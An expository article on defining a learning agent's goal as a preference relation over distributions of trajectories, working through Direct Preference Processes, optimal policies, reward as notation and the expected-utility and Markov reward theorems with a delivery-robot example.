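# Preference relations over distributions of trajectories as the goal of a learning agent

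## Trajectories, policies and the distributions they produce

A preference relation over distributions of trajectories specifies a learning agent's goal without giving anything a numerical score. The agent, such as a robot or a chatbot, acts in an environment where chance plays a part, so any one way of behaving can lead to many different trajectories, or runs, each with its own probability. The preference relation specifies which of any two such probability distributions over runs is at least as good as the other.

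Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents learning by trial and error, usually defines the goal differently. A designer chooses a reward, a number for each thing that can happen, and the agent tries to collect as much of it as possible. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat these numbers as a notation. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and on their account it gets its meaning by referring to a preference over behaviour. This raises the questions of which preferences the notation can express and whether an agent could do without it. Answering either question requires a precise description of what a run is and where its probability comes from.

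### Histories and environments

At each time step the agent receives an observation, meaning whatever reaches it from outside, such as a camera image or a typed message, and then chooses an action. The definitions here follow Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*. They start from the observations that the agent might receive, which form a finite set $\mathcal{O}$, the actions open to it, which form a finite set $\mathcal{A}$, and a horizon $T$, the number of actions in a run. A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. It starts with a single observation and grows by one action and one observation at each step:

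$$\mathcal{H}_0=\mathcal{O},\qquad \mathcal{H}_{t+1}=\mathcal{H}_t\times(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{O}).$$

A trajectory is a complete history, meaning one of length $T$. The horizon $T$ is finite because the intended feedback comes from people ranking runs, and they cannot rank a run that never ends. The agent can still train on any number of runs.

With two observations, two actions and two steps, there are 2 histories of length 0. Each step multiplies the number by 2 × 2 = 4, which gives 8 histories of length 1 and 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 trajectories. Ten steps would already give over two million. (The count depends on the bookkeeping. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, begin a history with an action, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, pair each observation with the action after it. On either convention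 two steps give 16. Nothing of substance hangs on this.)

An environment consists of a distribution $\rho_0$ over the first observation and a rule $\rho(o\mid h,a)$ for the probability of observing $o$ next, after the whole history $h$ and action $a$. In the textbook model, the Markov decision process, the agent sees the full state of its environment, and what comes next depends only on that state and the latest action. This definition requires neither assumption. For example, a door may open only if the agent pressed a switch twenty steps ago, even if the agent sees the same closed door either way. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a language model in conversation. The user's messages are the observations, the model's replies are the actions, and the user's next message may depend on everything that either side has written.

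*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu et al., 2021) points out that the inside of the environment can be arbitrarily complicated, because the agent interacts with it only through actions and observations. A designer can therefore treat the environment as a device that samples the next observation given the history and the action. Abel and colleagues note that Markov decision processes, and their variants in which the agent sees only part of the state, are special cases of history-dependent environments, so a theorem about the general case covers them too.

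The questions of which policy is best and whether a best policy exists at all have answers whether or not any agent could find them from experience. It is fair to worry that an agent could learn nothing in a world with so few constraints, but that worry has much less force against these questions. A history never recurs within a run, because each history is longer than the one before, and *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses the objection that learning needs some structure or repetition in the environment. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed systems should keep learning, uses the same model and states that the agent cannot reset the environment or return to an earlier history.

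### Policies and induced distributions

A policy is a rule $\pi(a\mid h)$ giving the probability of each action after each history. It is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action. In the small case with 32 trajectories, the agent acts after 2 + 8 = 10 different histories, so there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ deterministic policies. There would be only four if the agent had to choose its action from its latest observation alone, using the same rule at both steps. Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between an agent and a policy that depends on the whole history. This view covers learning agents too, because such a policy already includes every way the agent changes its behaviour in response to what it has seen during the run.

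Some histories cannot happen whatever the agent does. A history is attainable if some policy reaches it with positive probability. This requires its first observation to have positive probability under $\rho_0$, and each later observation to have positive probability given the history and action before it. Attainability therefore depends only on the environment. Abel and colleagues use the narrower notion of a "realizable" history, which must also have positive probability under the particular agent. The difference matters when we ask how a policy behaves after an event it would never bring about.

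Put a policy and an environment together and they produce a probability distribution over trajectories, the induced distribution. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls the corresponding object a history distribution. Write $D^\pi(h)$ for the distribution that results from starting at history $h$ and following $\pi$ from there. Once the run is over there is nothing left to chance, so for a complete trajectory $h_T$ the distribution $D^\pi(h_T)$ puts all its probability on $h_T$. For any shorter history,

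$$D^\pi(h_t)=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\pi(a\mid h_t)\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\rho(o\mid h_t,a)\,D^\pi\big(h_t\cdot(a,o)\big),$$

where $h_t\cdot(a,o)$ is the history with action $a$ and observation $o$ added at the end. The formula works backwards from the last step. To find the distribution at a history, take the distributions at all the histories one step longer and average them, weighting each by the chance that the policy picks the action and the environment answers with the observation.

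For a single trajectory this comes down to multiplying along the way. Suppose that a run of two steps always starts with observation $o_0$, that each later observation is $o_0$ or $o_1$ with equal chance, and that the policy picks action $a_1$ with probability 1/4 after every history and $a_0$ otherwise. The trajectory $o_0, a_0, o_0, a_1, o_1$ then has probability

$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{3}{64}.$$

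### A delivery robot

The following example is small enough to work out by hand. A robot stands at a depot with a parcel and makes one choice. If it takes the road, it delivers fast with probability 0.99 and crashes with probability 0.01. If it takes the path, it delivers slowly for certain. There are four observations (depot, fast delivery, slow delivery, crash) and two actions, with $T=1$. On paper that allows 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 trajectories, but most of them are nonsense, such as a run that begins with a crash and ends at the depot. The environment makes three attainable:

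- *fast*: depot, road, fast delivery
- *slow*: depot, path, slow delivery
- *crash*: depot, road, crash

Each choice is a distribution over these three. The last two rows of the table need the idea of a mixture.

| | *fast* | *slow* | *crash* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, $R$ | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Path, $P$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12P$ | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| $0.9R+0.1P$ | 0.891 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

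Given distributions $A$ and $C$ and a probability $p$, the mixture $pA+(1-p)C$ gives each trajectory $p$ times its probability under $A$ plus $(1-p)$ times its probability under $C$. Bowling and colleagues describe it as a procedure that draws a trajectory from $A$ with probability $p$ and otherwise draws one from $C$, which is perhaps the easier way to think of it. Mixing road and path changes only the probabilities of the three trajectories. Each run still follows one of them, and none goes half the way by road and half by path.

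Mixtures can come from the agent or from the world. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose its route, its policy induces $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12P$. If the robot always tries the road, but roadworks close it on one day in ten and force a detour along the path, the result is $0.9R+0.1P$ (treating a forced slow delivery as the same outcome as a chosen one). The road is also a mixture of a guaranteed fast delivery and a guaranteed crash. The recursive formula above repeats this mixing at each step, with the environment mixing over observations and the policy mixing over actions. This is why the axioms of expected utility, which determine when a reward can represent a preference, are largely about how preferences behave under mixing.

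From the depot, the robot can produce exactly the distributions $pR+(1-p)P$, where $p$ is its probability of taking the road. No policy can guarantee a fast delivery or give an even chance of *fast* and *crash*. A preference relation covers every distribution over the trajectories, including those the agent cannot produce. The environment determines which ones it can.

### The usual objective

In the reward formulation, the designer supplies a function $r$ that gives a number for each history, and the agent looks for a policy whose induced distribution maximises the expected sum

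$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(H_t)\right],$$

where $H_t$ is the history at time $t$. Many versions of reinforcement learning discount later rewards, so that they count for less. With a finite horizon and a reward that can depend on the whole history, that adds nothing new, because the designer can build the discount into $r$.

If the robot's reward is 10 for a fast delivery, 6 for a slow one, −100 for a crash and 0 at the depot, the road has an expected reward of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 and the path 6, so the robot takes the road. If a crash is −1,000 instead, the road's expected reward falls to −0.1 and the robot takes the path. The two are equal when a crash is −390. A designer who wants the path therefore has to decide, in effect, how many fast deliveries would offset a crash, and for any finite answer, the road becomes the better choice again if the chance of a crash is small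 enough. Whether that is a defect depends on what the designer wanted. Most people accept some risk of an accident for the sake of speed, and a reward expresses that kind of trade naturally.

The claim that rewards are always enough is called the reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2004). It holds that any goal an agent is meant to achieve can be adequately described as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". Abel and colleagues assume the hypothesis in their work on continual learning. Bowling and colleagues argue against simply accepting or rejecting it, and look for the conditions a goal must satisfy for it to hold. This requires a way to express goals without presupposing a reward, so they use a preference relation.

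### Orders without numbers

A binary relation on distributions is a set of ordered pairs of distributions. We write $A\succeq B$, read "$A$ is at least as good as $B$", when the pair $(A,B)$ belongs to the relation. (Colaço Carr and colleagues write this as $B\preceq A$, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry.) $A$ is strictly preferred to $B$, written $A\succ B$, if $A\succeq B$ holds and $B\succeq A$ does not. If both hold, $A$ and $B$ are indifferent, written $A\sim B$.

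So far the definition permits almost any relation, including one that never compares two different distributions. Two conditions narrow it considerably. A relation is transitive if $A\succeq B$ and $B\succeq C$ imply $A\succeq C$. This excludes strict cycles. If $A$ were strictly preferred to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, an agent choosing among the three could never settle on one, because another would always be better. A relation is complete if, for every pair $A$ and $B$, at least one of $A\succeq B$ and $B\succeq A$ holds. A relation with both properties is a total preorder.

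Someone who is indifferent between two options judges them equally good, while someone whose preferences are incomplete has no preference at all between some options, not even indifference. Bowling and colleagues illustrate indifference with someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana, and for incompleteness they point to work on whether one can compare justice with mercy. In the robot example, let $A\succeq B$ mean that $A$ has at least as high a probability of *fast* as $B$ and no higher a probability of *crash*. This relation is transitive but incomplete, since the road does better than the path on speed and worse on safety, which leaves the two incomparable. If $A\succeq B$ instead means only that $A$ has no higher a probability of *crash*, the relation is a total preorder, because any two probabilities can be compared. The path is then preferred to the road, and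 a guaranteed slow delivery ties with a guaranteed fast one. The relation is called a "preorder" because different distributions may tie.

Planning with preference relations instead of a numerical objective is an old idea. Mitten (1974), in *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, applied it to dynamic programming, which solves a multi-stage problem one stage at a time, and gave conditions under which the procedure still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. Sobel (1975) extended the approach to infinite horizons, and Henig's *Multiattribute Shortest Path Problems* (1994) lists an earlier application by Brown and Strauch in 1965. Mitten assumed a separate set of preferences for each state, whereas the Direct Preference Process of Colaço Carr and colleagues has a single relation over distributions of trajectories. They consider this more reasonable because people usually give feedback on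 whole trajectories or segments of them.

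## A goal stated as a preference relation

Colaço Carr and colleagues define a Direct Preference Process as a tuple

$$(\mathcal{O},\mathcal{A},T,e,\succeq)$$

of observations, actions, a horizon, an environment $e=(\rho_0,\rho)$ and a binary relation on the distributions over trajectories. The relation is the whole goal. There is no reward, and the definition does not even require the relation to be transitive or complete (those conditions come in only when a theorem needs them). The word "direct" refers to feedback. People may compare whole runs, compare short segments, or grade each run once at the end, and a developer may or may not fit a reward to their answers. The Direct Preference Process leaves all of that out and starts from the ordering that the feedback conveys.

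### Best from every attainable history

A policy $\pi$ is optimal in a Direct Preference Process if

$$D^{\pi}(h)\succeq D^{\pi'}(h)\quad\text{for every attainable history } h \text{ and every policy } \pi'.$$

An optimal policy must be best from every attainable history, which is stricter than being best from the start. Suppose the delivery robot has a second choice halfway along the road. It can keep to the speed limit, which leaves the chance of a crash at 1%, or speed, which raises the chance to 2%. The designer prefers whichever distribution has the lower probability of a crash, so the robot should take the path. Compare two policies that both take the path. One would keep to the limit if it were on the road, and the other would speed. From the depot they induce the same distribution, a slow delivery with probability 1. Only the first is optimal, because the robot could have reached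 the halfway point under some other policy, and from there the second policy is more likely to crash.

Someone who cares only about runs that start at the depot may find this stricter than necessary. It does match ordinary practice in reinforcement learning. If a reward expresses the relation, Colaço Carr and colleagues show that a policy is optimal in their sense exactly when it has the highest expected remaining reward at every attainable history. (Each $D^\pi(h)$ is a distribution over complete trajectories, so it includes what happened before $h$. But all policies share that past, and the rewards already collected drop out of the comparison.)

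An optimal policy must also be comparable with every other policy. The incomplete relation described earlier favours a distribution only if it does at least as well on both speed and safety. In the one-step example, taking the road more often raises the probabilities of *fast* and *crash* together, so two of the robot's distributions are comparable only if they are identical. Therefore no policy is optimal, although none is worse than any other.

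### Stating the goal without an environment

Bowling and colleagues also start from a binary relation, but theirs covers distributions over finite histories of every length. It can compare a certain run of five steps with a coin toss between a run of three steps and a run of a hundred. The environment plays no part in the goal. It comes in only when someone compares two policies. Let $D_n^{\pi}$ be the distribution over histories of length $n$ that $\pi$ induces in a given environment. Then $\pi_1$ is at least as good as $\pi_2$ if and only if there is some $N$ such that

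$$D_n^{\pi_1}\succeq D_n^{\pi_2}\quad\text{for all } n\ge N.$$

Suppose more deliveries are always better. One robot delivers a parcel every second step. Another spends its first ten steps looking for a shortcut and then delivers at every step. After $n$ steps the first has made about $n/2$ deliveries and the second $n-10$, so the second catches up at $n=20$ and stays ahead after that. Its policy is therefore better under this definition, however far behind it was at first. A Direct Preference Process with a horizon of 15 ranks the first robot's policy higher because it compares the two policies only at step 15.

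The two definitions treat the environment more similarly than they appear to. A Direct Preference Process contains an environment, but its preference relation also covers distributions that the environment rules out, so one can pair the same relation with another environment. For example, the robot with rewards of 10 for a fast delivery, 6 for a slow one and −1,000 for a crash prefers the path when the road has a 1% chance of a crash. If better weather cuts that chance to 0.1%, the road's expected reward rises to 8.99 and the robot prefers the road, although its goal is the same. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, count this separation of the goal from the environment's mechanics as an advantage of expected utility theory, especially when the environment is complex or unknown.

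Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals over histories of what the agent observes from goals over histories of what its designer observes. The designer may see more than the agent. For example, a customer can see that the robot left the parcel in a puddle, even if the robot has no sensor for puddles.

### Why a ranking of trajectories is too little

Ranking individual trajectories would be simpler than ranking distributions over them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study goals of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. These goals can be quite detailed, for example that the agent should reach its destination safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reach a halfway point within twenty. If neither the agent nor the environment behaves randomly, each policy leads to one trajectory, so the ranking is enough to choose between any two policies.

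In the delivery robot example, a ranking of trajectories does not determine what the robot should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two robots both have rewards of 10 for *fast* and 6 for *slow*, but a crash is −100 for the first and −1,000 for the second. Both rank *fast* above *slow* above *crash*, yet the first takes the road and the second takes the path. If we rescale the rewards so that *fast* is 1 and *crash* is 0 for both, the road, with its 1% chance of a crash, is worth 0.99 to either robot. A slow delivery is worth about 0.964 to the first, which is less than the road, and about 0.996 to the second, which is more. Any value for *slow* strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same ranking of the three trajectories, so only a comparison with a gamble can distinguish these values.

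A preference relation on distributions of trajectories includes a ranking of individual trajectories, because it covers distributions that put all their probability on a single trajectory. Extending a ranking of trajectories to all distributions requires a rule, and any such rule adds information that the ranking does not contain.

### Why a ranking of policies is a different thing

A designer could also rank ways of behaving instead of outcomes. The same 2021 paper considers Markov decision processes without a reward, and deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state. A "set of acceptable policies" divides these policies into good and bad, and a "policy order" ranks them in more detail. Abel and colleagues want more than a single best policy because it leaves the other policies unranked. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire, for example, the instruction to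 reach the goal as fast as possible identifies the best behaviour but does not settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

The full order is also useful in practice. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training an agent to find an optimal policy is sometimes infeasible. An objective that ranks all the policies as desired is then more likely to give a useful training signal than one that only makes the right policy optimal. A relation on distributions also serves this purpose, because it ranks policies by the distributions they induce.

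However, a ranking of policies is specific to one environment. "Path above road" was right for the robot with the −1,000 penalty when the chance of a crash was 1% and wrong when it was 0.1%, and nothing in the ranking indicates when to reverse it. Bowling and colleagues also raise a more philosophical objection, based on the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If the goal is already a policy, little is left to compute, since the agent only has to carry the policy out or rewrite it in another form. This objection seems right when the set contains only one acceptable policy. It has less force when the designer has ranked a long list of policies by some rule, although one would then need to know the rule as well.

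The "steady state" type of counterexample, which Bowling and colleagues take from the 2021 paper, shows most clearly how ranking policies differs from ranking distributions. There are two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The agent starts in $s_0$. The designer accepts only one policy, which takes $a_2$ in $s_0$ and $a_1$ in $s_1$. Neither this policy nor the one that takes $a_2$ in both states ever reaches $s_1$, so the two produce the same run, and no reward can make one better than the other.

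Rewards share this limitation with every total preorder on distributions. Completeness applied to the pair $(D,D)$ gives $D\succeq D$, so two policies that induce the same distribution tie. Bowling and colleagues therefore diagnose the example as a violation of their definition of policy preference, since the designer prefers one policy to another although their outcomes are identical.

That may not be a good reason to dismiss the designer's preference. Suppose two guards both go a whole career without drawing a weapon, but one of them would have fired at the slightest provocation. An employer who knew this would want the other one. In most cases a preference over distributions can capture this, because the employer's real worry is that a provocation might have happened. If a provocation has any positive probability, however small, the guards induce different distributions. The only preference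 left out is one for a better disposition even when the occasion for it is certain never to arise. A relation on distributions over trajectories cannot express that preference, because it is about what the agent is like.

The optimality condition of Colaço Carr and colleagues recovers part of the distinction. If some other policy could take the agent into $s_1$, the histories that end there are attainable, and an optimal policy must act well from them. Two policies can then be equally preferred from the start even though only one is optimal, as with the robot that would have sped. If no policy can lead to $s_1$, no attainable history contains it and the distinction disappears.

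### Performance functions

A numerical performance function $\varphi$ assigns a number to each distribution over trajectories, and the relation follows from it:

$$A\succeq_{\varphi}B\iff\varphi(A)\ge\varphi(B).$$

Colaço Carr and colleagues use a language model as their example, with $\varphi$ measuring how well it does with a given user, but $\varphi$ can be almost any function. For the robot, it might be minus the average delivery time, with an extra penalty for how much that time varies. The relation is a total preorder for any $\varphi$, because the ordering of the real numbers is complete and transitive.

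A reward gives one kind of performance function, the expected sum of rewards. Under this function, the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts, so a fair coin toss between $A$ and $B$ is worth halfway between them. A penalty for variation breaks this property, because tossing a coin between a reliably fast robot and a reliably slow one produces variation that neither had.

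Some total preorders do not come from any performance function, however odd. Suppose that the designer prefers the lower probability of a crash and uses the probability of a fast delivery only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues call this kind of order lexicographic and note that no single number can reproduce it.

Suppose some $\varphi$ did represent this preference. For any crash probability $c$ below 1, the worst distribution with that probability makes all the remaining deliveries slow, and the best makes them all fast. The best must have a strictly higher $\varphi$ than the worst, so there is an interval between the two values. At a higher crash probability $c'$, even the best distribution is worse than the worst at $c$, so the interval for $c'$ lies entirely below the one for $c$. Every real number $c$ from 0 up to but not including 1 therefore has its own interval, and no two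 overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so each $c$ would have a different rational number. This is impossible, because there are uncountably many values of $c$ and only countably many rational numbers.

The impossibility applies to the relation on all distributions. In the one-step example, the robot can produce only the distributions $pR+(1-p)P$. Each has a different crash probability, so ties never arise and $-p$ represents the preference. The lack of a performance function may therefore be harmless for a designer who is certain about the environment, but it is a problem if the goal is also meant to apply in other environments.

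### Reward as notation

If a performance function or a reward exists, it is never unique. For example, doubling the robot's rewards of 10, 6 and −100 and adding 5 gives 25, 17 and −195. The expected reward of the road rises from 8.9 to 22.8 and that of the path from 6 to 17. The robot still chooses the road, and its preferences between all other distributions also stay the same.

Abel and Ho build on this fact using the distinction from linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. They argue that two reward functions similarly mean the same thing when they refer to the same preference.

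Rewards also need a rule for combining them. The sequence 2, −1, 0, 4 comes to 5 if we add the entries and to 4 if we take the largest, and those two rules can order the same pair of runs differently. Reinforcement learning usually adds rewards over time, often with a discount, and averages over random outcomes. Abel and Ho regard even the resulting value as notation. A value of 4.3 is meaningful only in comparison with other values.

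The distinction explains why a seemingly harmless change of reward can change the goal. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, sets the additional goal of beating the previous day's time. If improvement earns a reward and backsliding carries no penalty, the best plan is to keep getting slower and then faster again. With a matching penalty for backsliding, the extra rewards don't change the best behaviour, so the original goal keeps its meaning.

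A number used as a reward can have a meaning before anyone decides what to prefer. Abel and colleagues give the example of a solar panel's financial cost, which describes the panel and measures immediate worth. As a statement of a goal, though, a price in cents leads to exactly the same choices as a price in dollars, which is enough for the argument.

### From preferred outcomes to preferred policies

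Abel and Ho interpret a reward as a preference over policies. Bowling and his co-authors start from a preference over outcomes and extend it to policies, ranking one policy above another if its outcomes are better from some time onward. Abel and Ho find this rule natural but add that it is "just one choice".

A small example shows how much can depend on it. Again let more deliveries be better, and suppose that time never runs out. Robot A delivers at steps 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on. Robot B delivers at steps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 and so on. A is ahead by one after steps 1, 5 and 9, B is ahead by one after steps 3, 7 and 11, and they are level in between. Here are three ways to compare them:

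- The rule of Bowling and colleagues gives no verdict, since neither robot is ever permanently level or ahead. The preference over policies is incomplete even though the preference over outcomes is complete.
- The long-run average gives a tie, at one delivery every two steps.
- Blackwell optimality, which compares discounted totals for all discount factors $\gamma$ close enough to 1, puts A ahead. Its lead is $\gamma(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma^2)$, which is small but always positive.

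All three are reasonable readings of "more deliveries are better". Bowling and colleagues describe their rule as one simple way to handle endless runs and mention alternatives by Sobel and by Pitis. A finite horizon avoids this problem because there is a last step at which to compare. The Direct Preference Process still requires a choice between judging a policy from the start and judging it from every attainable history.

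### The cost of generality

With finitely many observations and actions and a finite horizon, a reward is a table. For two observations, two actions and two steps there are 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 histories, so a reward that depends on the whole history takes 42 numbers. For ten steps it takes about 2.8 million. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as one reason to study Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest observation and action and here take four numbers, however long the run. (The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and his co-authors gives the conditions under which a goal fits into so small a table.)

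An arbitrary relation on distributions can't be written out as a table, because even the robot's three trajectories have infinitely many distributions over them, and the relation has to cover every pair. Finite lists of real numbers can't give every relation its own description either, even if we consider only total preorders. To see why, pick any set $S$ of distributions and form a total preorder by preferring everything in $S$ to everything outside it and treating all other pairs as ties. Different sets give different preorders, except that the empty set and the set of all distributions both make every pair a tie. So there are at least as many total preorders as there are sets of distributions, which is more than there are real numbers, and therefore more than there are finite lists of real numbers.

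Nobody would want most of these relations, and a useful one can be short. A preference for the lower probability of a crash takes one line to state, with or without a tie-breaker. But a designer who states a goal as a relation gives up a common format. A programmer can write one algorithm that accepts any reward table, whereas a relation must first have some structure that an algorithm can use. Abel and Ho remark that description length and computational complexity have been somewhat absent from work on preferences, and they leave these questions open.

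Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including orderings of distributions over trajectories and direct orderings of policies. For each pair, they ask whether one formalism can express every policy ranking that the other can, in every environment. They suspect, but do not prove, that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable to optimise in general.

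## When the goal can be written as a reward

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that settles when a single number per outcome can replace a preference relation. It has four conditions, or axioms. If the outcomes are trajectories, the axioms must hold for all distributions $A$, $B$ and $C$ over them:

- Completeness: $A\succeq B$ or $B\succeq A$, or both.
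- Transitivity: if $A\succeq B$ and $B\succeq C$, then $A\succeq C$.
- Independence: for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A\succeq B$ if and only if $pA+(1-p)C\succeq pB+(1-p)C$.
- Continuity: if $A\succeq B\succeq C$, there is a $p$ from 0 to 1 such that $pA+(1-p)C\sim B$.

Completeness and transitivity make the relation a total preorder. Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with food. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and some chocolate to the same toss between a banana and the chocolate, however the coin is weighted. Continuity requires that, given a good, a middling and a bad option, some gamble between the good and the bad one is exactly as good as the middling one.

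The theorem is that a relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$, giving each trajectory $\omega$ a number, such that

$$A\succeq B\iff\sum_{\omega}A(\omega)\,u(\omega)\ \ge\ \sum_{\omega}B(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

Each sum is an expected utility. We can multiply $u$ by a positive number or add a constant to it without changing any preference, and no other change of $u$ preserves both the preferences and the rule of averaging. (Colaço Carr and colleagues, who state the theorem for trajectories, call independence "convexity" and continuity "interpolation".)

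### A utility for the delivery robot

The robot has three possible trajectories, and its designer prefers *fast* to *slow* and *slow* to *crash*. Set $u(\textit{fast})=1$ and $u(\textit{crash})=0$. By continuity, some gamble between *fast* and *crash* is exactly as good as *slow*. Suppose that gamble has a 0.995 chance of *fast* and a 0.005 chance of *crash*, so $u(\textit{slow})=0.995$. The road, with its 1% chance of a crash, has an expected utility of 0.99, so the robot should take the path.

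The axioms lead to the same conclusion without any averaging. The road and the break-even gamble both give *fast* with probability at least 0.99 and *crash* with probability at least 0.005. They differ only in the remaining 0.005, which goes to *crash* on the road and to *fast* in the gamble. Since *fast* is better than *crash*, independence makes the gamble better than the road. The path is as good as the gamble, so by transitivity it is also better than the road.

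Independence also lets us replace *slow* with its gamble inside a larger mixture. For example, a distribution with probabilities 0.3 for *fast*, 0.6 for *slow* and 0.1 for *crash* is as good as a gamble that gives *fast* with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.995 = 0.897 and *crash* otherwise. We can reduce every distribution this way to a gamble between *fast* and *crash*, and the probability of *fast* in that gamble is the distribution's expected utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, work through a similar example with four outcomes and note that proofs of the theorem build the utility the same way.

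If *fast* has a reward of 10 and *slow* has a reward of 6, as before, this designer's crash has a reward of −790, since (6 + 790)/(10 + 790) = 0.995. Few people could come up with that number directly. They may find it easier to say whether they would accept one crash in a hundred, or one in a thousand, in exchange for speed. With ten such questions, each halving the remaining interval, the designer can find the break-even probability to within a thousandth.

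### Comparisons that carry intensity

A preference for *fast* over *slow* does not by itself show how strong the preference is. Comparisons between mixtures do. Suppose that $A$ is better than $B$ by exactly as much as $C$ is better than $D$. If a utility exists, then $u(A)-u(B)=u(C)-u(D)$. Move the negative terms across and halve both sides:

$$\tfrac12u(A)+\tfrac12u(D)=\tfrac12u(B)+\tfrac12u(C).$$

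Because the utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities of its parts, this is the same as

$$\tfrac12A+\tfrac12D\sim\tfrac12B+\tfrac12C.$$

Bowling and colleagues use this step to express a quantity without mentioning numbers for the outcomes. They also do it for ratios. If $A$ exceeds $B$ by $\alpha$ times as much as $C$ exceeds $D$, then

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}A+\tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}D\ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}B+\tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}C.$$

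The robot's designer has already made a comparison of this kind. *Slow* exceeds *crash* by 0.995 and *fast* exceeds *slow* by 0.005, a ratio of 199. With $\alpha=199$, $A=D=\textit{slow}$, $B=\textit{crash}$ and $C=\textit{fast}$, the left side of the formula is *slow* and the right side is the same break-even gamble as before, with one chance in 200 of a crash.

"Intensity" here means willingness to take a risk. A designer who hates gambling and one who thinks speed hardly matters could give identical answers, and their utilities would then be the same. This makes no difference when choosing between policies, because the two designers would make the same choices.

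### A reward with a long memory

The theorem gives one number for a whole run, whereas a reward comes in instalments. Bowling and colleagues can fill the gap because their relation also covers shorter histories, down to the empty history $\varepsilon$. Write $h\cdot t$ for the history $h$ with a transition $t$, meaning one observation and the action after it, added at the end. The reward for $t$ after $h$ can then be the change in utility:

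$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

When we add these rewards over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the full history minus the utility of the empty one. So the four axioms are enough for the reward hypothesis, provided that the reward can depend on the whole history so far.

A Direct Preference Process compares only complete trajectories of a fixed length, so its preference relation does not determine the utility of an unfinished trajectory. A designer can set the reward to zero until the last step and then give the trajectory's full utility, $u(\omega)$. The designer could also give part of that reward earlier, because Colaço Carr and colleagues' version of the theorem fixes only the total reward for each trajectory, up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant.

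Suppose a customer needs one parcel and has no use for a second. A run has utility 1 if it includes at least one delivery and 0 otherwise. The first delivery then gets a reward of 1 and each later one gets 0, so whoever gives the reward has to remember whether a parcel has arrived. This takes only one bit of memory, but Bowling and colleagues warn that in general a reward that depends on the history requires complete memory of it, which a bounded agent or observer may not have.

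### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues add a further axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, which guarantees a Markov reward. Here the transition goes at the front. Write $t\cdot A$ for the distribution that puts $t$ before every history drawn from $A$. The axiom requires each transition $t$ to have a number $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1 such that, for all distributions $A$ and $B$ over histories,

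$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

This is the ratio formula with $\alpha=\gamma(t)$, so $t\cdot A$ exceeds $t\cdot B$ by $\gamma(t)$ times as much as $A$ exceeds $B$. Adding $t$ to the start of both $A$ and $B$ can leave the preference between them unchanged, weaken it or erase it, but cannot reverse it.

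If $\gamma(t)=1$, each mixture gives its two outcomes equal probability. Suppose $t$ is an hour's wait, $A$ is an excellent run and $B$ is a poor one. One mixture is an even chance of $A$ after the wait or $B$ without it, and the other is an even chance of $B$ after the wait or $A$ without it. The designer must be indifferent between the two mixtures, however much better $A$ is than $B$. If $\gamma(t)=\tfrac12$, waiting halves the difference in value between the two runs. If $\gamma(t)=0$, nothing that happens after $t$ matters.

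The Markov Reward Theorem is that a relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility that obeys $u(\varepsilon)=0$ and

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where the reward $r$ and the discount $\gamma$ depend only on the transition, and where the expected utility of any distribution represents the preference as before. For a run of three transitions, the utility is $r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$.

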